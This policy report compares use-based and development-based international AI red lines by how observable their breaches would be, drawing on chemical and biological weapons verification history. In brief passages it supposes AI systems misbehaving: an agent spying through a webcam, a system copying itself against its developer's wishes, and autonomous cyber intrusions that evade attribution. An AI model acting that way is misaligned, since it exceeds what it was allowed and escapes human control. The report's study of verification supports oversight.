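# Use-based and development-based AI red lines, and how observable a breach of each would be

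## Red lines, the stage each one targets, and what makes a breach observable

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a specific prohibition that holds in all circumstances. This report covers international red lines, which states would agree on and answer to one another for breaching. One proposed ban on use would stop governments from letting an AI system decide on a nuclear launch. A proposed ban on development would stop anyone from training a model beyond a stated level of dangerous ability, even if nobody ever used the model. Breaches of these bans would leave different evidence, in different places and at different times, and some might leave almost none that outsiders could find.

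The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures have signed, including a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organizers offer examples of red lines but don't endorse any particular one. Red lines would be stricter than what AI companies have already promised, because they allow no exception for risks that a company has mitigated. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading companies pledged to set thresholds at which a risk would count as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a company that adds enough safeguards may carry on.

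In early December 2026 no such agreement exists, and the deadline will almost certainly pass unmet. The organizers had also outlined a milder goal for the same date, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement opening them. The nearest thing so far is a statement of 22 September in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The statement opens no negotiations, and the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed it. On the same day President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders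 call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That extends the diplomatic timetable into 2027. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists his proposed contents as testing, standards, transparency and independent oversight. The list includes no prohibitions, so a framework finished on time might still contain no red lines. Narrower efforts have also gone slowly. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a decision to hold more talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military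 decisions, but neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### Uses, behaviors and stages

Advocates usually divide red lines into uses and behaviors. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Stuart Russell and eight other members of an expert council, makes this division. Use lines, such as the European Union's limits on AI video surveillance, restrict what people do with AI. Behavior lines restrict what the system itself does, no matter who asked for it. For example, an AI agent would cross a behavior line if it spied through a webcam to finish a legitimate errand its user had given it.

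A use line and a behavior line can cover the same activity. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD.AI blog in support of the campaign, gives the example of surveillance of public places. A use line forbids anyone to deploy a system for that purpose, even if the system is capable of it. A behavior line requires the developer to build a system that will not do it, even when a user orders it to or tries to trick it.

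This division sorts red lines by whose conduct is at fault, and so by the kind of rule that fits. For uses, the World Economic Forum piece anticipates penalties after the event, as with most rules on human conduct. For behaviors, it anticipates a mixture of penalties and conditions that developers must meet beforehand, such as licensing or a documented case that the system is safe. It also says a red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable and universal, but none of these properties determines whether an outsider would notice a breach.

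A ban can apply at four stages: development, when someone trains or builds a system; possession, when someone holds it, which for an AI model means holding a file of trained parameters; release, when someone makes it available to others or lets it run outside the laboratory; and use, when someone does something with it. A development-based line forbids training, building or possessing a kind of system, whether or not anyone ever uses it, while a use-based line forbids certain uses by people or states. A behavioral line can apply at development, release or use, depending on its wording.

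The examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* show how much the two ways of sorting red lines differ. Its list of uses includes a ban on deploying systems with superhuman powers of persuasion, which partly concerns release. Its list of behaviors includes the uncontrolled release of AI agents capable of cyberattacks, although release is a human action. The same list includes developing a system *capable* of replicating itself without authorization. A laboratory could breach that ban with a system that had never made a copy, so the evidence would be a test result. The World Economic Forum version instead prohibits AI systems from autonomously creating copies of themselves, which makes the copying the breach and a copy running somewhere the evidence.

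Neither list includes training past a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability) or past a stand-in for one, such as the amount of computation used in training. The idea does come up around the campaign. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that participants at a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025 discussed milestones in ability that could justify slowing or stopping development. The table places the five lines that the following sections examine.

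| Proposed line | Category in the Global Call | Stage at which the ban takes hold |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding on a nuclear launch | Use | Use |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Behavior | Release and use |
| AI-enabled mass persuasion | Use | Release and use |
| Training past a capability threshold | Not listed | Development and possession |
| Self-replicating AI systems | Behavior | Development, release or use, depending on the wording |

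A government that hands launch authority to an AI system breaches a ban on use on the day it changes its procedures, even if no missile is ever launched. Outsiders may see nothing, so the right-hand column is not a scale of visibility.

### The four parts of observability

Observability here means how well outsiders can detect, identify and attribute a breach in time. Detection is noticing that something happened. Identification is showing that it was the banned act rather than a similar but permitted one. Attribution is showing who did it, well enough for other states to act. Discovery is timely if it comes before the harm is irreversible.

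The effects of a breach can be obvious long before anyone knows its cause. If a country's electricity grid failed, millions of people would notice within seconds. Investigators would then have to rule out a software fault and a human intruder before concluding that an AI agent had acted on its own, and they would still have to connect the agent to a government or a company. This could take until long after the blackout. The Future Society reports that participants in London thought breaches involving military AI would be hard to identify, because an inspector can watch a human approve every decision without knowing whether the human considered it or merely rubber-stamped it.

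A simple condition connects the first three parts to deterrence. A would-be violator gains something from the breach and pays a penalty only if other states detect it, recognize it for what it is and establish who was responsible. The threat deters a violator who weighs the two when

gain < *p* × penalty, where *p* = chance of detection × chance of identification × chance of attribution.

Each probability after detection assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. The last column gives the penalty needed to deter a violation, as a multiple of the violator's gain.

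| Breach | Detection | Identification | Attribution | *p* | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas attack | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.68 | over 1.5 × gain |
| Hidden chemical weapons factory | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.13 | over 7.5 × gain |
| Autonomous cyber intrusion | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 | over 8.3 × gain |

The factory and the intrusion have nearly the same *p* for opposite reasons. Hardly anyone finds the factory, but its location on a government's territory leaves little doubt about whose it is. The victim of the intrusion usually notices that something is wrong, but it is hard to show that an AI agent acted autonomously, and on whose behalf.

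So the remedies differ as well, and an agreement that spent its whole budget on sensors would do a lot to enforce the ban on the factory but very little to enforce the ban on intrusions. If inspections raised the chance of finding the factory from 0.2 to 0.6, *p* would triple to 0.40. Detecting every intrusion would raise *p* for intrusions only from 0.12 to 0.15. To bring it near 0.40, investigators would have to double the chance of identification to 0.6 and raise the chance of attribution to 0.8.

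The formula leaves out a lot, most importantly how soon a breach is discovered. It treats a breach discovered in a week the same as one discovered in ten years. Delay gives the violator longer to benefit, and it can reduce the penalty if the breach has by then made the violator too strong to punish. For some harms, such as a system spreading beyond control, even certain punishment comes too late to reverse the damage, though a high *p* may still deter the next violator.

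False alarms also weaken deterrence, since a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If an innocent state runs a risk *q* of the same penalty, the condition becomes gain < (*p* − *q*) × penalty. With *q* at 0.05, the penalty needed to deter the cyber intrusion rises from about 8 to about 14 times the gain. *p* only covers the steps up to attribution, and whether other states would then have the will to punish a powerful offender may well be the largest uncertainty.

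Finally, the condition assumes that somebody decides to commit the breach, as a general does when ordering a gas attack. A developer whose system copies itself against the developer's wishes has made no such decision, so a penalty can only encourage care beforehand. The post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concludes that liability and fines cannot deter behaviors that lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and that developers should have to demonstrate compliance before release. It concedes that developers of many current systems probably could not do so. Proof in advance would ease the problem of timeliness, but only for developers who submit to the check, and someone would still have to find any secret program.

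### Why states refuse to be watched

More inspection can raise the chance of discovering a breach, but states often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, without revealing so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also see the base, its defenses and whatever else is there. A deal is possible when little inspection is needed or when inspectors would learn little else, but no level of access satisfies both sides when verifying compliance requires deep inspection that exposes weaknesses.

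Their model gives a fuller version of the deterrence condition. One state may secretly arm, and another watches. An agreement that relies on intelligence alone can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds within one period with probability λ, and success is worth *W* − *V*, the difference between being newly armed and being punished. The left side is what a cheater stands to lose. *S* is the surplus from sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict, τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt, and δ discounts the future. The larger the payoff from successful cheating, the higher τ must be. A state with advanced nuclear technology therefore needs closer monitoring under a limit of zero warheads than under a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden warheads matter more when the other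 side has none.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI less well. The first is that there is only one suspect, so attribution never arises. The second is that a successful attempt always becomes public, because a newly armed state wants others to know its strength, which is why λ appears in the left-hand bracket next to τ. A government that had secretly trained a banned AI model might prefer to keep quiet, in which case exposing the breach would depend much more on detection.

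The historical evidence comes from arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs after the 1991 Gulf War, by 1996 at the latest, but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputes centered on Saddam Hussein's palaces and on the security office that had hidden the weapons programs and also protected him. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the 2003 invasion followed. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared what inspectors would learn about the regime's security, not what weapons they would find.

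Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count hulls without permission. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

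During the Cold War, a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, while the SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also needed inspectors, because mobile launchers could escape satellites. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides settled on narrower access. At a missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

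Other causes were also at work in these case histories. Between the failed freeze and SALT I, satellites improved, but missiles also became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence noted that the Soviet space and missile programs shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. Both changes helped, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

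Political scientists who study dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, separate two properties that matter in these cases. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military application from the civilian one. It determines how much monitoring an agreement needs if it bans the military application but permits the civilian one. Integration is how widely the technology is used in the economy and the armed forces. It determines how much an inspector would learn beyond whether the agreement had been breached.

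Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since one enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is fairly isolated from other military and commercial activity, which helps explain why states admit international inspectors to nuclear sites. Maritime technology is used everywhere, but a battleship is easy to tell from a freighter. Satellites came to be both hard to distinguish and widely used. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and by the 1980s satellites served much of the American military and a growing share of commerce. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

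AI looks more like satellites than like either of the others. Nearly the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and the difference between the two uses may lie inside the software. Inspectors with enough access to check might also learn much else about what the system does. An outside inspectorate could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a state complies, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But Coe and Vaynman point out that such a body works only if both sides trust it to be impartial and to keep their secrets, and Iraq had good reason not to trust its inspectors.

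Development can sometimes be the right stage at which to draw a line. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning freely available material into warheads. Production is easier to observe because it needs large plants that are few in number and slow to yield results. Making the warhead is a small, quick job that a state could pass off as testing ordinary explosives. For AI, much depends on whether training a dangerous model is similarly large and slow, or is small, quick and easy to disguise.

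States could instead ban acts and watch for their effects, which requires far less access to laboratories. They would then learn of a breach only once it had begun to do damage. That may be tolerable where the damage is limited and a penalty can deter repetition, but it is a poor arrangement for a system that nobody can shut down.

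## Chemical weapons: attacks that were seen and production that stayed hidden

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left governments free to make and store them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans developing, making and keeping them, and inspectors check for compliance. The two treaties cover much the same weapons, so we can compare how breaches of each kind of ban were discovered.

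Large gas attacks usually became known within days or weeks. Secret production often stayed hidden for a decade or more, and it typically took a whistleblower, a defector, a lost war or the fall of a government to expose it. This comparison has a bias that nobody can fully remove, because it leaves out programs that no one exposed and poisonings that no one recognized as chemical attacks.

### Two treaties

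The Geneva Protocol entered into force in 1928 and had 146 parties in April 2025, according to the disarmament specialist Jean Pascal Zanders (2025) in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Zanders points out that it belongs to the laws of war and did not itself limit acquiring or stockpiling chemical weapons. Many governments joined on the condition that they could retaliate with gas if attacked with it, which in practice made the Protocol a promise not to use gas first. This condition also gave them a respectable reason to keep stockpiles. The Protocol, barely a page long, set up no inspectorate, no procedure for investigating an alleged attack and no penalty.

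The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts how the protocol's negotiators also tried to control toxic chemicals but ran into the dual-use problem, because industry needed many of them. Without a treaty that first outlawed chemical warfare, they had no legal basis for regulating these chemicals. The ban on use therefore came first, and Zanders credits it with laying the foundation for the later ban on the weapons themselves.

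The Geneva Protocol did not forbid making poison gas, although the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to make it. Germany manufactured about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, the first nerve agent, during the Second World War, when fear of retaliation helped keep the main powers from using gas against each other on the battlefield. The Allies did not learn that nerve agents existed until 1945, when they captured German shells.

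The Convention closed that gap. Under Article I (*CWC Treaty*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), each party promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations to use them. It must also destroy any it has.

A ban on production has to define what nobody may produce, which is difficult for chemicals. People have used chlorine to purify drinking water and, since 1915, to kill soldiers. The Convention addresses this by defining chemical weapons according to purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Shells and bombs specifically designed to spread such chemicals also count, even when empty. The definition therefore covers poisons that no one has yet invented,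 but an inspector who finds a tank of chlorine cannot tell from the tank what its owner plans to do with it.

### How the inspections work

Each government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and any plant that has made them since 1946. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit the declared sites, compare the stocks with the declaration and seal them. They stay on site while a destruction plant is running, to stop anyone diverting weapons between storage and destruction.

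A second system covers civilian industry. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 holds agents with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a country may possess no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in ink and can be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Companies report production above set quantities. Inspectors visit a sample of the sites, usually with two to five days' notice, and check that the records, equipment and chemicals there match the declared activities.

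Companies feared that inspectors would carry off trade secrets, which is the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe for military sites. The OPCW addressed this partly with chemical analyzers that inspectors can run in a "blinded" mode. This mode compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the Convention and reports only the matches, so inspectors don't see the company's other ingredients.

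The weakness of routine inspections is that they only go to places a government has declared. Challenge inspections are meant to cover the rest. Any party that suspects a breach can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, on which 41 governments sit, can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention's scope.

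The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can then dispute how large an area they may enter, and up to 108 hours, or four and a half days, can pass between their arrival and their access to the site. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and search departing vehicles. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours. The government may cover equipment, switch off computers and limit the inspectors to a random selection of rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it is hiding is innocent. In four and a half days, a government could remove papers and some equipment, but it probably could not clean every trace of a nerve agent out of a factory's pipes and soil.

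No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one needs to give a specific address, which may reveal how its spies obtained the information. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state is more or less cleared. The accused state may also respond with a challenge of its own. Because the procedure went unused, we don't know how well it would work against a determined cheat, although the possibility of an inspection may have discouraged some cheating.

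### Iraq

In 1983 Iran complained to the United Nations that Iraq was attacking its troops with gas. The Secretary-General sent four specialists to Iran in March 1984. They examined patients and an unexploded bomb, and laboratories in Europe analyzed their samples. Before the end of the month they reported that someone had dropped bombs containing mustard gas and tabun, but they did not say who. A further mission in March 1986 named Iraq as responsible.

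By then the war had more than two years to run, so the investigators had completed detection, identification and attribution early enough for other countries to respond. The Security Council condemned Iraq's use of gas that same month but imposed no sanctions, and several powerful governments preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one. Iraq continued its chemical attacks, and in March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians. In the deterrence condition, the probability *p* was close to one, but the penalty was close to zero. The most useful response came from countries whose companies had been selling Iraq the ingredients. They tightened their export rules, and in 1985 they formed the Australia Group to coordinate them.

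The UN missions could investigate attacks, but the Protocol gave them no right to inspect the factories. Western intelligence agencies suspected that a large complex near Samarra, which Iraq described as a pesticide plant, was producing chemical weapons. The full extent of the program emerged only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire. The inspectors, from the UN Special Commission, later supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of agent.

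Even those inspectors, whose rights went well beyond those in the Convention, needed years to uncover Iraq's VX production. Iraq at first admitted only to laboratory research on VX, a more lethal and persistent nerve agent than sarin. The inspectors gathered records from foreign suppliers that did not fit this account. Then, in August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq handed over many documents, which it claimed he had hidden on a chicken farm, and conceded that it had made nearly four tonnes of VX. The admission came more than four years after the inspections began and eleven years after the UN first confirmed the gas attacks.

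Iraq also led to the opposite error, a belief in a stockpile that no longer existed. In the summer of 1991, it had secretly destroyed many of its weapons without keeping proper records. Inspectors could later show that weapons were unaccounted for, but not whether they still existed. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found corroded shells from before 1991 but no stockpile. To enforce a ban on possession, inspectors have to distinguish hidden weapons from weapons that were destroyed without proper records. Attacks seldom raise this difficulty, because inspectors can examine victims and samples.

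### Novichok

Around 1971, Soviet chemists began developing a family of nerve agents known as Novichok. Some of the ingredients resembled ordinary industrial chemicals, and the agents were not on the lists that diplomats were drawing up for the Convention. As far as is publicly known, no foreign government discovered the program through monitoring.

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute that ran the program, revealed it. His job had been to measure the chemical traces that the institute released into the air and water, to make sure foreign intelligence services could not detect them. He found levels that he considered dangerous to people living nearby, and he grew angry that the work went on while Soviet and then Russian leaders negotiated a ban. He published a first article in October 1991, which attracted little notice, and a second with Lev Fedorov in September 1992. The authorities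 arrested him the following month for disclosing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994. The prosecution made his account more believable, because by charging him with disclosing secrets, the state implied that they were real.

Russia signed the Convention in January 1993 and later declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world. It did not declare a Novichok program and denies that it ever had one. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The British government announced on 12 March that the poison was a Novichok agent, and the OPCW confirmed the identification of the chemical a month later. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility.

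It therefore took about twenty years for the development work to become public, but only eight days for Britain to identify the attack. British chemists recognized the poison so quickly because the West had known about these agents since the 1990s, largely thanks to Mirzayanov. An attack on a few people with an unfamiliar agent can easily pass for illness or an ordinary murder. In 1995 the Russian banker Ivan Kivelidi and his secretary died after someone put a toxic substance on his office telephone. Russian investigators traced the poison to a state chemist, but the link to Novichok became widely known abroad only after Salisbury. Knowing what a state has developed therefore also makes it easier to identify use.

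In 2019 the Convention's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first time they had changed that list. The general definition already covered these agents, but listing them gave inspectors and customs officers specific chemicals to look for.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. A UN team already in the city to investigate earlier allegations began interviewing survivors and collecting samples of blood, soil and rocket fragments within days. The United Nations' *Report on the Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons in the Ghouta Area* (2013) concluded that attackers had used chemical weapons "on a relatively large scale". The team submitted it to the Secretary-General on 13 September, 23 days after the attack, and he passed it to the Security Council three days later.

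Syria was not a party to the Convention until 14 September, when it joined under the threat of American airstrikes and as part of a deal between the United States and Russia. It declared a stockpile of around 1,200 tons, according to Nidal Sheikhani, director of the Chemical Violations Documentation Center in Syria, as reported by the state news agency in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). Ships carried the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. The confirmation of an attack led to the removal of a stockpile, which ordinary diplomacy had failed to achieve.

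The declaration was false, and the inspectors suspected this early on. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (24 May 2026) counts 26 issues with the declaration since 2014, of which only 7 had been resolved. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The OPCW had detected from inconsistent samples and figures that something was wrong, but it could not show what Syria was hiding or where. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to complete its declaration and take other steps. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended several of its rights in the organization.

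Attacks continued in the meantime. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) lists a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018, and notes that the United States answered each with airstrikes. Inspections of production cannot reveal plans for a chlorine attack, because any country with a water system has chlorine, and a cylinder of it becomes a weapon when somebody decides to use it in an attack. The Convention forbids holding chlorine for that purpose, but in practice the attack is the first evidence of a breach.

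Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. They learned that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the program, in addition to the 26 that Assad had declared. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples. Buried barrels contained chemical warfare agent. The new government handed over large quantities of documents, and Sheikhani spoke in October of around 100,000. He also described shell companies in several countries that had bought ingredients for the old regime while evading sanctions.

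The main discovery came in May 2026, when the OPCW reported that several undeclared sites in Syria's coastal and central regions held dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Fadel Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026) puts the number of munitions at more than 70 and adds that inspectors found sarin ingredients. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the same type as those fired at Ghouta (United Nations, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). The UN had confirmed the Ghouta attack in 23 days, but finding the undeclared rockets took inspectors twelve years and nine months.

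The inspectors had worked on Syria's declaration for most of that time. The breakthrough came from the change of government rather than from any new sensor or legal power. The people who now controlled the sites and the archives wanted the inspectors to succeed.

Destruction has since begun. In June Syria declared one more production facility, a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Nakamitsu's September briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. The bombs were in the Convention's category three, which Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) describes as unfilled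 munitions and other equipment for releasing chemical agents. Because the bombs were empty, they are evidence that Assad kept back the means to deliver gas, but not of how much gas he kept.

OPCW head Sabrina Dallafior told the organization's members on 24 November that a team had identified what it believes is more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons earlier that month, the state agency reported (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). A day earlier, at the same conference, a Syrian minister announced that the country had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification and called it a historic turning point (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

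The search in Syria may never finish, because evidence of production can decay, burn or be stolen even when the government cooperates. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told *Arms Control Today* that he doubted anyone could produce a completely accurate declaration, and he blamed part of the difficulty on Israeli airstrikes and the wider regional conflict. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the authorities had reported them to the OPCW.

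### Yellow rain

The three cases so far suggest that outsiders can usually confirm an attack. Yellow rain is the main exception. From the mid-1970s Hmong refugees from Laos, and later refugees from Cambodia, described aircraft that sprayed a yellow substance on their villages, after which people bled, vomited and died. In September 1981 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, said there was physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies in Southeast Asia were using mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. The evidence then came mainly from a leaf and a stem. The State Department later attributed more than 6,000 deaths in Laos to chemical attacks.

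If true, this would have breached the ban on use and the ban on toxin weapons, in force since 1975. The UN General Assembly had already set up a group of experts. Laos and Cambodia did not let them in, so they interviewed refugees in Thailand, often long after the events. In 1982 they reported that they could not call the allegations proven but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence either.

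The physical evidence then weakened. British and other laboratories did not find the toxins in their samples, but found a lot of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, and several colleagues proposed that the yellow spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which fly out in large groups and defecate together. In 1984 he and two bee specialists stood under a shower of these droppings in Thailand. An American government team re-interviewed witnesses and found many of their accounts unreliable.

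Bees can explain the spots but not the reported deaths. Some researchers still maintain the testimony and medical records together point to chemical attacks of some kind, and the American government never withdrew the charge. Others think refugees who had lived through conventional bombing, hunger and disease connected their illnesses with a harmless yellow residue. More than forty years later, nobody is likely to settle whether chemical attacks took place.

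Nearly everything that helped investigators at Ghouta was missing here. The villages were remote, and the accused governments controlled access. Samples arrived late, with no reliable record of who had handled them. No one had measured how much of these fungal toxins occurs naturally in the region, so a positive test would not have proved much. The supposed weapon was also unfamiliar, whereas laboratories knew exactly what sarin leaves in blood and soil. A gas attack is observable when investigators get prompt access, the agent is known and a large group of victims falls ill at once. Without these conditions, a ban on use can be as hard to enforce as a ban on production.

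### A production ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectorate to check compliance and does not require declarations like those under the chemical treaty. A government that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where five countries, including the most likely suspects at the time, hold a veto.

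The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, but at about the same time it greatly expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the program was inside Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Despite its size, the program was hard to detect because fermenters for vaccines look much like fermenters for weapons, and the buildings had a plausible civilian purpose.

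An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. On 2 April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died over the following weeks. Word reached the West within months, and in 1980 the United States publicly raised the possibility of a treaty violation. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Infected meat does cause anthrax outbreaks, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found the explanation plausible. Outsiders therefore knew about the outbreak but couldn't establish its cause. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible. Meselson then led a team to the city, and in 1994 it published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

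Human sources revealed the wider program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four sites, where it saw much that looked suspicious but was met with denials. Yeltsin admitted the violation the following year, when it had lasted about as long as the treaty.

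Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet biological weapons program. Ten years after Pasechnik's defection, governments were negotiating a verification system for the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the proposed inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of biodefense programs and drug companies. The objection has some force because microbes multiply, so a country can keep a small starter culture instead of a stockpile. But the Soviet program included very large production plants, and regular visits would at least have forced its managers to keep up their cover stories in front of specialists.

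### What the production ban achieved

The Chemical Weapons Convention led to the destruction of the world's declared chemical weapons, which no ban on use can match, even though the record so far makes bans on production look weak. The declared stockpiles had held more than 72,000 tonnes of agent in eight countries. The last of them was eliminated on 7 July 2023, when the United States destroyed its final declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin. Joanna Roper, in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*, welcomed the result on behalf of Britain as progress toward ending the use of chemical weapons. The superpowers had built these arsenals legally under the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production.

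The Chemical Weapons Convention deserves only part of the credit for the destruction of stockpiles. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, because the weapons were old and had started to leak, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had. Russia relied heavily on foreign money to build its destruction plants. The Convention originally allowed ten years for the work, but it took twenty-six. The treaty assured each side that the other was destroying its weapons too, and created an obligation that outlasted changes of government. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, gives much of the credit to the OPCW's intrusive powers of verification, as well as the taboo against gas.

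The duty to declare also revealed weapons that foreign governments had not publicly identified. In 1992 India signed a joint statement with Pakistan in which both countries denied having chemical weapons. In 1997, as a new party to the Convention, India declared more than 1,000 tonnes of mustard gas, which it had destroyed by 2009. It disclosed the weapons because it no longer wanted them and the treaty gave it a respectable way to admit having them, not because a spy or defector forced it to. The table includes this case and the others, along with that of Libya, which joined the Convention in 2004 but did not declare part of its stockpile.

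| What a state concealed | When it came to light | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| German nerve agents | 1945 | Allied troops captured shells |
| Soviet Novichok program | 1991–92 | A whistleblower published articles |
| Soviet biological weapons program | 1989–92 | A director defected and a new president admitted it |
| Iraqi production of VX | 1995 | Inspectors pressed with supplier records and a minister defected |
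| Indian mustard gas | 1997 | India declared it under the Convention |
| Libyan mustard gas shells | 2011 | Rebels overthrew the government and its successor declared them |
| Syrian rockets and bombs | 2026 | The government fell and its successor helped inspectors |

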